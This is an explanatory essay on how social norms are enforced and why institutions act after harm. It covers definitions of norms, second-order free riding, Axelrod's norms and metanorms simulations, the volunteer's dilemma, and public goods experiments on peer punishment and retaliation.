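# Does Society Act Only After Harm? How Norms Are Enforced and Why Institutions Respond Late

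## What norms and sanctions are, and what acting only after harm means

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people in a group usually follow and expect one another to follow, and those who break it face disapproval or worse. Examples include queuing, returning favours, keeping promises and not staring at strangers. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) note in an encyclopedia entry that people pick up and enforce the norms of their communities from an early age, and that these rules can work without being written into law. A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes on a person for breaking a norm or a law, from a frown or gossip to a fine or a prison sentence.

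Do societies deal with harmful behaviour only after it has done damage, and how far do shared norms depend on many ordinary people being willing to enforce them? Both questions are hard to answer without first settling what counts as a norm and what "only after" refers to.

### Norms as behaviour and norms as expectations

Scholars define norms differently. In their *Introduction* to a collection of studies on how norms arise, Hechter and Opp identify two main definitions. Some writers reserve the word for behaviour that people feel they ought to perform whatever the consequences for themselves, as when a man risked his life in a duel to save his honour. Others apply it to any regular behaviour that people would be worse off for departing from.

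The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the best-known definition of the less demanding kind. In *Evolution of Norms* (1986), he wrote that a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they are seen not to. This definition makes a norm a matter of degree, so researchers can follow its growth or decay. Axelrod knew that beliefs are often easier to study than conduct, since an interviewer can ask about them, but he chose conduct because it matters most for many purposes. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson likewise took routine sanctions as sufficient evidence that a rule is in force. *Norms in Law and Economics* cautions that punishment by third parties commonly reflects real disapproval, but in theory people could keep it up merely as a convention.

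Defining norms by conduct and punishment leaves out people's reasons for following them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that some norms carry no sanctions, and that people often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. Conduct can also be a poor guide to whether a norm exists. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Ik, a people then close to starvation, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch. An observer would have counted few acts of sharing, yet a norm of sharing shaped what the Ik did every day. Counting punishments can also mislead, because a prohibition that everyone respects produces none.

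Philosophers have mostly started from expectations instead. Cristina Bicchieri gives the fullest version in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), which covers situations where people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. In her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will comply only if they also believe that those others may reward or punish them. The rest comply because they consider what others expect of them legitimate.

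These conditions distinguish norms from habits. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning would carry on if the neighbours stopped, so tooth-brushing is a habit, whereas someone who tells the truth might well stop if everyone else lied. Bicchieri also distinguishes between whether a norm exists and whether people follow it. A norm exists if enough people hold the conditional preference, but they follow it only if enough of them also believe that the conditions are met, so a norm can lie dormant and later revive.

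This account does not explain how the expectations arose or came to confirm one another. The expectations can also be wrong. In the early 1970s, all the landlords researchers interviewed in Oregon were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain a norm that most people privately dislike. Anyone studying enforcement needs both approaches, because Axelrod's definition identifies the events to look for and Bicchieri's explains why a fall in punishment does not necessarily mean that a norm is disappearing.

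### Who does the enforcing

Laws are also rules with sanctions attached. Hechter and Opp describe legal norms as deliberately designed, written in precise texts and enforced by a specialised bureaucracy, whereas social norms often arise without planning and remain unwritten. The philosopher Jon Elster argues in *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989) that specialists enforce the law out of self-interest, since they would lose their jobs if they didn't, while members of the general community enforce social norms, and not always out of self-interest.

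Many rules fall on both sides of that line. Theft, for example, is both a crime and a disgrace. The specialists don't have to work for the state, either. Buchholz, Falkinger and Rübbelke (2011), in *Non-Governmental Public Norm Enforcement in Large Societies*, give the example of environmental groups, which pressured makers of detergents containing phosphates in the 1970s. Such groups employ professionals but depend on voluntary donations, and potential donors can always leave the giving to others.

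A government can tax people to pay for its police. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, observe that nobody can levy a tax to pay for the enforcement of a norm, so those who enforce it have to take on the burden voluntarily. Posner and Rasmusen argue that this does not always leave societies with too little enforcement, partly because some norms are bad and it is better to enforce those weakly.

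How much enforcers must do to uphold a norm also depends on the sanction. Posner and Rasmusen distinguish six kinds and illustrate them with a drunk driver who hits a bus and kills a child. The driver has wrecked his own car (an automatic sanction), feels guilty, and is ashamed in front of his neighbours. His employer discovers that he is an alcoholic (an informational sanction). The child's parents condemn him, and the whole community shuns him.

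Norms differ in how much they need willing enforcers. Some violations bring their own penalty, such as a wrecked car, without anyone having to impose it. Guilt depends on effort that parents and teachers made years before. A professor whose arrest has been in the papers can feel shame in front of colleagues who never mention it. An employer who gets rid of an unreliable worker benefits from doing so. Only condemnation and shunning require people to make themselves worse off in order to punish, and when one member of a group does this to another, researchers call it peer punishment. A norm that rests on conscience, or on people avoiding bad partners for their own benefit, can survive a fair amount of public indifference.

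### Free riders and the public goods game

David Hume explained in 1739–40 why volunteers are hard to find. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if either doesn't do his part. A thousand can hardly manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. A free rider is someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces the temptation to three conditions: what each person receives depends mainly on what others contribute, each person gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's.

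Economists study the problem in the laboratory with the public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group equally. The version in Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, has become a standard one. Four people each receive 20 tokens. They decide at the same moment how many to pay in, and every token in the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A player's income is therefore

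20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (total contributions).

The textbook publisher CORE Econ explains in its classroom version that the fund turns each token into 1.6 tokens for the group. The player who paid it in gets back only 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The table gives a player's income when everyone pays in either all 20 tokens or none.

| How many of the other three pay in | Income if you pay in | Income if you keep your tokens |
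|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute, and with the original 20 if none does. A lone free rider gets 44 while the other three get 24. Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens, so players who care only about their own income will all keep them, and each will end with 12 fewer than if all had contributed.

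A factory that limits its pollution, or a motorist who waits in the queue, gives something up for a benefit that goes mostly to others, just as someone who pays toward a shared benefit does. Enforcing a norm can require the same kind of sacrifice, and someone who follows the norm but leaves others to enforce it is called a second-order free rider.

### Three senses of "reactive"

People who complain that society only reacts may mean quite different failures. Suppose a town requires dance halls to keep fire exits unlocked.

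Nearly all penalties follow a violation, but a violation can be punished before it causes harm. For example, an inspector who finds a locked exit can fine the owner even though there has been no fire and nobody is hurt. Well-drafted rules often forbid dangerous acts so that the authorities can step in before anyone is injured.

Even when the violation is itself the harm, as in an assault, a penalty imposed afterwards can prevent harm because people expect it. In the game, free riding gains a player 12 tokens. If free riding then carries a one-in-two chance of losing 30 tokens, the expected loss is 15, so a player who goes by average income will contribute. If the chance is one in four, the expected loss is only 7.5, and free riding is again the more profitable choice. When Fehr and Gächter let players punish one another after seeing what each had contributed, contributions rose sharply, which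 they attributed to the credible threat to would-be free riders.

A penalty that works well may never fall on anyone. Posner and Rasmusen give the example of a young woman for whom a job is worth 40, and who could gain another 30 by stealing from her employer undetected. If her parents have raised her to feel guilt that would outweigh the 30, she will not steal. An employer who can tell how she was raised will hire her, and she will never feel that guilt because she never steals.

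Now suppose that a hall lines its ceiling with a new kind of foam that no rule mentions. The foam catches fire, the smoke kills several dancers, and the council bans the material. The ban may well prevent the next such fire, but it could not have deterred the owner from using the foam before the first one, because it did not yet exist. The response lag is the time between the first occurrence of a harm and an enforced rule against it.

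The usual objection to the council punishing the owner anyway, to teach others to be careful about things no rule covers, is that people need to know the law beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* describes law as a framework for people's plans and expectations, and people can't plan around a rule announced after the event.

The distinction is somewhat less clear in courts. In common-law countries, judges develop rules while deciding disputes about past acts, and Waldron (2016), in *Notes to The Rule of Law*, records the complaint that such law is inherently retroactive. Jeremy Bentham compared it to the way a man makes laws for his dog, by waiting until the dog does something he dislikes and then beating it. An owner who suspects that a court will hold him liable for any careless fire does have a reason to ask questions about the foam. But that reason comes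 from an existing general duty, and it is probably weaker when a new danger is less like those the courts have dealt with.

In the last version of the story, the rule about exits is twenty years old, but the town has stopped inspecting and the owners know it. Then a crowd dies behind a locked door, newspapers report it, and inspectors visit every hall within a month. The rule and the fine already existed, but attention came late. Because owners had almost no chance of being fined, the rule had lost most of its power to prevent harm.

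In reactive governance, officials make or apply rules and penalties only after a harm has occurred. The late ban on foam and the late inspections are both examples. Anticipatory governance is the opposite and applies rules, tests or limits beforehand. A fine for a locked exit where there has been no fire is anticipatory, even though it punishes something already done. So evidence that societies punish violations after they happen does not show that they wait for harm before acting.

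The dance hall also shows how the two questions connect. A guest who notices the locked door can tell the owner off, which is ordinary norm enforcement. She can also call the fire department, and an inspector with hundreds of buildings to cover may have no other way of finding out in time. Later the department may need her as a witness. If she and the other guests say nothing, the department may not learn about the door until there is a fire. Officials also have their own methods, such as routine inspections and laboratory tests, and no guest could have judged the foam by looking at it. But for harms that bystanders can see, how late an institution acts depends partly on whether they are willing to object.

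## Why enforcing a norm is itself a shared burden

A guest who tells the owner of the dance hall to unlock the exit risks a quarrel or being thrown out. If the owner unlocks it, everyone in the hall is safer, including the guests who noticed the locked exit and said nothing. Those guests are second-order free riders because they obeyed the fire rules themselves but left someone else to object.

Suppose one player in the four-player public goods game spends 3 tokens shaming a free rider into paying in all 20 next time. The fund then returns 8 more tokens to each player. The objector gains 5 tokens overall, while the two contributors who kept quiet gain 8 each. If the shaming costs 10 tokens instead, the objector loses 2, although the three contributors together still gain 14. In both cases the quiet contributors do better than the objector. Much of the disagreement about enforcement is over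 whether objectors more often gain or lose by acting.

Strimling and Eriksson (2014), in *Regulating the regulation*, describe the usual argument before disputing it. Punishing takes at least some time and energy, so selfish people will not do it, and selfish behaviour goes undeterred. The group therefore needs a second rule requiring its members to punish. But enforcing that rule also takes effort, so the group needs a third rule to make people enforce the second, and so on without end.

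### Axelrod's norms game

In *Evolution of Norms*, Axelrod modeled the problem in a computer simulation with 20 players. In each round, every player gets one chance to break the norm, or defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 players loses 1. Before choosing, the player learns how likely each other player is to see the defection, a probability the program picks at random between 0 and 1. Anyone who sees the defection can punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

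Each player acts according to two fixed traits rather than by reasoning, and each trait is set at one of eight levels from 0 to 1. Boldness is the risk a player will run, so a player defects whenever its boldness is higher than S. Vengefulness is the probability that a player punishes a defection it has seen. After four rounds, the program adds up the scores. Players at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves in the next generation, those at least one below leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional random mutations. The copying can represent people imitating whoever is doing well.

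Each of the 19 other players sees a defection with probability S and then punishes it with probability v, the general level of vengefulness. A defector can therefore expect 19·S·v punishments of 9 points each, a loss of 171·S·v points. Defecting gains the player 3 points, so it is worthwhile only when S·v is below about 0.018. If the others punish half of the defections they see, defecting is worthwhile only when each has less than about a 3.5% chance of seeing it. If they punish one in seven, the limit is about 12%. (The exact threshold for S·v in the simulation is slightly higher, about 0.024, because copying depends on relative scores and a defection also lowers everyone else's.) With this many potential punishers, even weak enforcement deters most defections, and boldness falls.

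Vengefulness then falls as well, because punishing still loses the punisher points and brings no benefit that the others don't also get. Suppose boldness has dropped to one seventh throughout the population. A player who punishes every defection it sees will lose about 1.6 points over the four rounds by doing so, while one who never punishes loses none and gets the same protection. The difference is small, but it favours lenient players in every generation in which anyone defects. Punishing doesn't improve the punisher's relative standing either, since someone who punishes 19 culprits loses 38 points while each culprit loses 9.

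Eventually v is so low that players can defect openly, and boldness rises again. By then a lone enforcer can do very little. If everyone defects at every opportunity, a player who punished every defection it saw would lose about 76 points over four rounds.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with a partly established norm, two with little boldness and little vengefulness, and two with the norm in ruins. He concluded that the norm would eventually collapse, though five such different results were weak evidence for this. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) confirmed his conclusion in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. They rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm almost always collapsed. They also showed mathematically that total collapse, with full boldness and no vengefulness, is the only state in which a single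 mutant can never do better than the rest.

### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcement. In his second game, a player who sees a defection and doesn't punish it can be punished too. Each of the 18 remaining players has the same probability S of noticing this omission as of noticing the original defection, and may then give up 2 points to take 9 from the player who failed to punish. A player's vengefulness determines how likely the player is to impose either kind of punishment. The norm became established in all five runs of 100 generations, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

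Galan and Izquierdo again did 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, using the same parameters. After 100 generations the norm held in nearly all of them, as Axelrod had found, but later it usually collapsed. The starting conditions did not matter in the long run, because mutation can carry the population from any state to any other.

The metanorm fails because the norm has been so successful. Once boldness is very low, the few defections that still occur are ones hardly anybody can see, and hardly anybody can see a witness ignoring them either. Such a witness can expect to lose 18·S·v·9, or 162·S·v, by looking away and 2 by punishing, so looking away loses less whenever S·v is below about 0.012. Lenient players therefore spread, and since they are also lenient towards other silent witnesses, looking away becomes safer still. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance while nobody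 defects, because it then has no effect on anyone's score, and the next defector meets little resistance.

The metanorm also owed much of its early success to enormous penalties. In a single round, a player can gain 3 points by defecting but lose up to 171 for having defected and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for failing to punish and the points a player loses by imposing that penalty to a tenth, which they considered more realistic, and the norm quickly collapsed and did not recover. The social psychologists Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi had earlier remarked that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

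Raising the temptation to defect from 3 to 10 had the opposite effect, and the norm held in almost every run. Players defected a little more openly, so those who ignored a defection were more likely to get caught, and vengefulness stayed high. A norm that people often have reason to break may be easier to keep enforcing than one that is rarely tested.

Few real groups keep the same rules and incentives for anything like a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nothing in the model fixes how long a generation lasts. That is fair, but a metanorm that delayed collapse for centuries would be good enough for most purposes. Their other results are harder to dismiss. When they tried another equally reasonable copying rule, in which the program repeatedly picks two players and copies the one with the higher score, the norm collapsed early. The model also assumes that people who punish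 offenders are just as keen to punish silent witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without that link.

### When one objector is enough

In Axelrod's games the punishments add up, and deterrence depends on many people being ready to impose them. But often one objection is enough. If a neighbour plays loud music at night, one complaint may end it for the whole building. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed situations like this, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everybody. Each person would prefer that someone else volunteer, but would rather volunteer than have nobody do it.

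Let b be the benefit to each person and c the cost of acting, with c smaller than b. Someone who acts is sure of b − c. Someone who waits gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts, and otherwise nothing. If everyone is in the same position and they cannot talk to one another, the natural solution is for each to act with the same probability, set so that acting and waiting are equally attractive. Let q be the probability that a given person waits. Then

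b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N people wait, so that nobody acts, is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when the burden of acting (c) is half the benefit it brings each person (b).

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
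| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | just under 50% |

As the group grows, each person becomes so much less likely to act that the chance of anyone responding falls too. Acting and waiting are equally attractive, so each bystander can expect an average payoff of only b − c, the same as from acting for certain. Diekmann linked the lower chance of a response to diffusion of responsibility, a term the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 after finding that people are less inclined to help in an emergency when others are present.

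Individuals may be less likely to enforce a norm when more people could do it, but a larger group can still be about as likely to respond. In *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) had 252 students in Zurich play a "stealing game". One player could take 50 units from each of the others, and any victim could then pay 25 to get everybody's money back. With two victims, each paid 47% of the time, close to the predicted 50%. With five, each paid 24% of the time, more than the predicted 16%. Przepiorka and Diekmann found no significant drop in how often somebody stopped the thief. This fits the individual rates, since if victims decide independently, at least one would pay in about 72% of cases with two victims and about 75% with five.

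Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested a range of group sizes, and their results contradict the theory more directly. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer. They could account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices in the model. Only one person has to volunteer, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who misjudges the odds or simply feels like acting. So diffusion of responsibility does affect each bystander, but it doesn't follow that a crowd is less likely to respond than a couple of people.

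### How differences in cost settle who acts

In the calculation above, everyone is identical, but people seldom are. The neighbour on the same landing can knock more easily than someone three floors up, and a bouncer runs less risk by stepping in than a slightly built guest does.

When the calculation is extended to people with unequal costs, the person best placed to act can, oddly, act less often. Suppose two victims can each recover 50, one at a cost of 25 and the other at a cost of 35. Each one's probability of acting has to keep the other indifferent between acting and waiting, so the lower-cost victim must act 30% of the time and the higher-cost victim 50%. In a simpler solution, the lower-cost victim always acts and the other never does.

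People can learn, without discussing it, to leave enforcement to the person who can do it at the lowest cost. In the same Przepiorka and Diekmann experiment, some groups had one victim who paid 25 to enforce the norm, while the other victims paid 35. The low-cost victim acted 88% of the time in groups with two victims and 73% in groups with five, and the other victims hardly ever did. The larger groups needed practice, but by the last five of the 15 rounds their low-cost victims acted 84% of the time, and the number of victims no longer made a significant difference.

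Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013) had drawn a bolder conclusion from an earlier experiment in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, arguing that costly punishment does not require a special taste for punishing, since a selfish person will also punish when the benefit to them exceeds the cost. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, then tested this with the "missing hero dilemma", a version in which the benefit does not exceed the cost, so a selfish player would never punish. Each group had one potential thief and three victims. In the second half of the experiment, a caught thief paid a penalty as well as returning the money.

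| Version of the game | Someone acted against the thief | Exactly one person acted | Thefts once there was a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting pays, equal costs | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Acting pays, one person has a lower cost | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| Acting loses money, equal costs | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Acting loses money, one person has a lower cost | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Someone punished the thief in 44% of thefts even when doing so lost them money and everyone faced the same cost, so many people evidently do like to punish. Giving one person a slightly lower cost cut the theft rate from 63% to 41%, about as much as making punishment profitable, which cut it to 39%. In the missing hero version, the low-cost person still lost money by punishing, so the difference in cost seems to have worked largely by signalling whose job it was.

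These groups had at most five victims, everyone could see the costs on a screen, and one action was certain to succeed. A guest in a crowded dance hall does not know who else has noticed the door or who has the least to lose by mentioning it.

### How well the proposed remedies work

Metanorms would help if people censured those who let offenders off. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate responses to behaviour such as listening to music through headphones at a funeral. People rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response in 31 of the 57 countries, and an angry remark in the other 26. This counts against a general duty to punish. But the offences were fairly minor, and approval of doing nothing fell as the behaviour became less acceptable, so the survey is limited evidence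 of how people regard those who ignore a serious wrong.

Such attitudes can change. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), participants in Quebec at first preferred inaction, but chose punishment more often after watching others punish. Horne (2007), in *Explaining Norm Enforcement*, found that people's concern for their relationships explained whether they enforced metanorms, but the costs and benefits of sanctioning did not. Metanorms may therefore be strongest among people who depend on one another, such as colleagues or close neighbours, and weak among strangers in a dance hall.

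Strimling and Eriksson review discouraging evidence on whether punishers also earn a good reputation that benefits them later. In one set of three experiments, players who had punished free riders received somewhat fewer rewards and more punishment than those who had not, though the differences were not always significant. In another study, people came to see punishers as more trustworthy over several rounds of play, but not as nicer. In a third, people choosing partners for later games tended to pick the punisher when the partner would be sharing out money, and the non-punisher when they would be sharing it out themselves. This preference hardly rewards punishers, since people favor them only when expecting to receive money from them. Punishers who were outsiders to the dispute did better, and people trusted them with more money.

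Reducing the burden on enforcers looks more promising. In the volunteer's dilemma with ten people, if the person who acts loses a twentieth of the benefit instead of half, the chance that nobody acts falls from 46% to about 4%. Gossip carries little risk because the target may never learn who started it, and Eriksson and colleagues found that people in richer countries tended to consider it more acceptable. But sanctions that are easy to impose are often mild. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the loss from punishing silent witnesses to a tenth, they also made the punishment ten times weaker, and the norm collapsed. And where many punishers have to act together, a smaller burden reduces the advantage of leaving the work to others but doesn't remove it. If punishers in Axelrod's first game lost only 0.2 points per punishment, they would score higher than the offenders they punished, but a player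 who kept the norm and never punished would still avoid that loss each time.

Theorists are still looking for conditions under which punishers can persist. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models a population of defectors, contributors who never punish, and contributors who pay to fine every defector in their group. The return on contributions varies with the make-up of the group, and the paper identifies when this variation favours cooperation and eases the second-order problem. If such conditions exist in real life, they depend partly on how much more the shared project yields when people support it.

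Groups can also decide on punishments together, which spreads the burden and keeps any one person from looking like a bully. They still need reliable information, because agreement does little to prevent mistakes when everyone has seen the same faulty record. *Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (2017) describes an experiment in which players either paid 20 units into a common fund or kept them, then saw a sometimes inaccurate record of who had paid. Making punishment depend on agreement among the players did not increase cooperation.

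### Norms that hold punishers back

Strimling and Eriksson think the search for remedies wrongly assumes that the main difficulty is a shortage of punishers. If it were, groups should have norms that oblige their members to punish. They looked for such norms in four surveys, mostly of people in the United States and India, and found mainly norms against punishing.

In the first survey, 528 people from around the world answered questions about a child who ate the sweets meant for two families, a nurse who came in very late, and a student who left a mess in a shared flat. Respondents approved of a reprimand from the child's own parent, the head nurse or the flatmate. They thought it inappropriate for the other family's parents, a fellow nurse or a visitor to do the same. The other family had lost its sweets and the fellow nurse had had to work harder, but respondents did not think this was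 enough to give either the right to punish.

Those who did have the right to punish were expected to use it with restraint. In the second survey, explaining to the offender what was wrong improved people's opinion of the punisher, while yelling made little difference. Doing nothing lowered that opinion, but slapping or beating the offender lowered it further. So some duty to respond fell on the person in the special position.

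Strimling and Eriksson found no such duty among equals. Their third survey described classmates, nurses or flatmates of the same standing, one of whom yelled at the offender while another let the matter go. The 200 respondents preferred the company of the one who let it go, and considered that person more trustworthy and more likely to consider others' interests. They thought the one who yelled was more likely to be an angry person, to punish unfairly and to damage morale. In the last survey, a group member who kept arriving late had to buy coffee for everyone. Respondents found this more acceptable when the group had handled more of the process collectively, from setting the rule to collecting the coffee. They tended to disapprove when one member had done it all on his own initiative.

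There are good reasons for such restraint. The accused may be innocent, and people who volunteer to punish may be acting out of anger, with little thought for the group. A harsh penalty can also make an enemy of an offender who might have become a useful member. Formal law imposes similar limits. Under China's seventh-century Tang Code, a person who avenged a parent's murder outside the law faced banishment for life. Strimling and Eriksson also point to laboratory studies in which enough people punish voluntarily, and in which the losses from punishment often cancel out much of what the group gains from better behaviour. On this view, punishment is not clearly a public good, and a group may need less of it, carried out by fewer people.

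This is a strong objection to models in which every witness ought to punish and anyone who doesn't is shirking. It also fits the stealing experiments, where groups did best when it was obvious who should act. But it doesn't show that there are always enough punishers. The surveys covered stolen sweets and late arrivals, and Strimling and Eriksson accept that people might have duties to punish in other situations. Willing punishers may also be a minority. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026) reports that among 2,010 people in Britain and the United States who played six economic games, the most common strategy was never to punish. A minority is enough when a single objection stops the offender, but may not be when it takes several.

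Norms of restraint can make the second-order problem worse. Someone without a recognised role who speaks up faces the usual unpleasantness of a confrontation and may also lose the goodwill of the people who benefit. Discouraging such people does little harm as long as whoever is responsible does their job. In the dance hall with the locked exit, the guests may reasonably think the door is the manager's or the fire inspector's responsibility. But if the manager locked it and the inspector has stopped coming, the same good manners that keep guests from bullying one another will also discourage them from complaining about the door.

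## What punishment by peers does in experiments

A player in the public goods game who cares only about income will never pay to punish anyone, even with the same partners for ten rounds. After the last round there is no future behaviour to improve, so punishing only loses the punisher money. Players who foresee this have no reason to contribute in round ten. Punishing someone in round nine therefore can't raise contributions in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Standard theory predicts that contributions will be zero whether or not players can punish one another.

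Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction on 112 students in early 1996. The students played the four-person game described earlier, with 20 tokens each, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then give each of them up to ten points. Each point cut the target's income for that round by a tenth. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, further points cost more, and giving all ten cost 30. Players did not learn who had punished them.

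In some sessions, groups of four stayed together throughout. In others, a computer sorted 24 people into new groups every round, so players were always among strangers. The table gives the average contribution in tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
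| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment. In the last round without punishment, 53% of the same people contributed nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment was introduced and dropped as soon as it was removed, so players evidently expected others to punish.

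Players were right to expect punishment for contributing little. In the fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two thirds of the round's income. Players who were punished after keeping some of their tokens usually contributed more in the next round. They did so in 89% of cases in fixed groups, with an average rise of 4.6 tokens, and in 78% of cases among strangers, with an average rise of 3.8 tokens.

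Economists were more surprised by punishment among strangers than by punishment in fixed groups. In a fixed group, a punisher can hope that the free rider will contribute more later. Among strangers, that benefit goes to whoever meets the free rider next. Fehr and Gächter ran two further sessions in which no two people met twice, and players contributed and punished in much the same way, even in the final round. In a 2002 follow-up, they called this altruistic punishment because the punisher gives something up and gets no material gain in return.

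People seem to punish out of anger. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 when the rest of the group had contributed between 14 and 18. The respondents' anger averaged 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 when the rest had contributed only 3 to 7. These encounters were imagined, but other experiments also suggest that anger is the motive. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, a review and model of such results, describes an experiment in which people punished about as much when others could not immediately see their punishments, which makes it hard to explain punishment as an attempt to teach the target a lesson.

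### When punishing costs more than it brings in

Punishment can leave a group poorer even when it raises contributions, because it destroys tokens. In the version that many later experiments use, the punisher pays 1 token to take 3 from the target, so the group loses 4. Each extra token contributed to the fund raises the group's total income by only 0.6 tokens. The group therefore recovers its loss only if each punishment point leads to nearly seven extra tokens in contributions, either at once or over later rounds.

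In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiments, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups were earning more with punishment by round four, and strangers by round nine. By the last round, punishment raised earnings by roughly 20% in fixed groups and 10% among strangers.

Punishers may do badly even when their group does well. *Winners Don't Punish*, by Dreber, Rand and colleagues, studied a repeated game in which players could cooperate, defect or pay to punish. According to National Geographic's *Winners don’t punish*, the most successful players responded to defection by defecting, while the least successful responded by punishing. With only one partner, a player can easily withdraw cooperation from the defector alone, but in a group of four, a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free rider.

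*The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news item on a study by Gächter, Renner and Sefton, reports that the three University of Nottingham economists suspected the experiments showing a net loss had been too short, so they compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. Bryner, in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, reports that over 50 rounds players earned much more with punishment than without it. They contributed more, and there was little need to punish free riders once they knew that others were willing to do so.

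Near the end of the long game, some players tried free riding or punished others with impunity. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports that Gächter considered this an artificial result of players knowing which round was last. His view seems fair for neighbours who expect to keep living next to each other, but less so for a project team about to break up.

### Hitting back

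Players in the 50-round game could punish anonymously and only once per round, which helped protect them from retaliation. Someone who objects to a colleague's behaviour rarely has that protection. In an experiment Nikos Nikiforakis reported in 2008, players could punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis (*In the long-run we are all dead*, 2012) then tested whether a long game would still make up for its early losses if players could retaliate. They assigned 120 students in Melbourne to groups of four, with ten groups in each of three versions of a 30-round game. The first version had no punishment. The second gave players one chance per round to punish anonymously. In the third, players kept the same identification number throughout, everyone saw who had punished whom, and further stages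 of punishment followed as long as anyone wanted to punish and could afford to. Players could take revenge, punish those who took revenge, or punish those who had left the punishing to others.

The table gives averages per player per round for the second half of the game. The last column can be calculated from the other two, since a player's average income without punishment is 20 tokens plus 0.6 tokens for each token contributed.

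| Version | Contribution | Income | Lost through punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | 0 |
| One anonymous chance | 14.8 | 27.7 | 1.2 |
| Open and unlimited | 12.5 | 24.3 | 3.2 |

Retaliation hardly reduced contributions in this experiment, unlike in the 2008 one. But some players feuded, and spending on punishment did not decline as it did in the anonymous version, where the loss from punishment fell from about 3.9 tokens in the first half to 1.2 in the second. Groups in the open version had no statistically clear gain in income over groups that could not punish. The difference in income between the open and anonymous versions was not significant either, with ten groups per version, so the study is better evidence that open punishment may not raise income than of how much worse it is than anonymous punishment.

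This makes metanorms look less attractive. The open version of the experiment let players punish those who failed to punish, as Axelrod's remedy requires, but it also let offenders punish those who had punished them.

### Punishing people who contributed

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same ten-round game, with and without punishment, among 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups kept the same members, and a player could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another member.

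Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some of them the increase was significant only on a lenient statistical test. It made no significant difference in the other five. In Boston, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens without punishment to 18.0 with it, and in Melbourne from 4.9 to 14.1. In Athens they averaged 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it, and in Muscat 10.0 and 9.9. Punishment also widened the gap between the most and least cooperative cities, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3.

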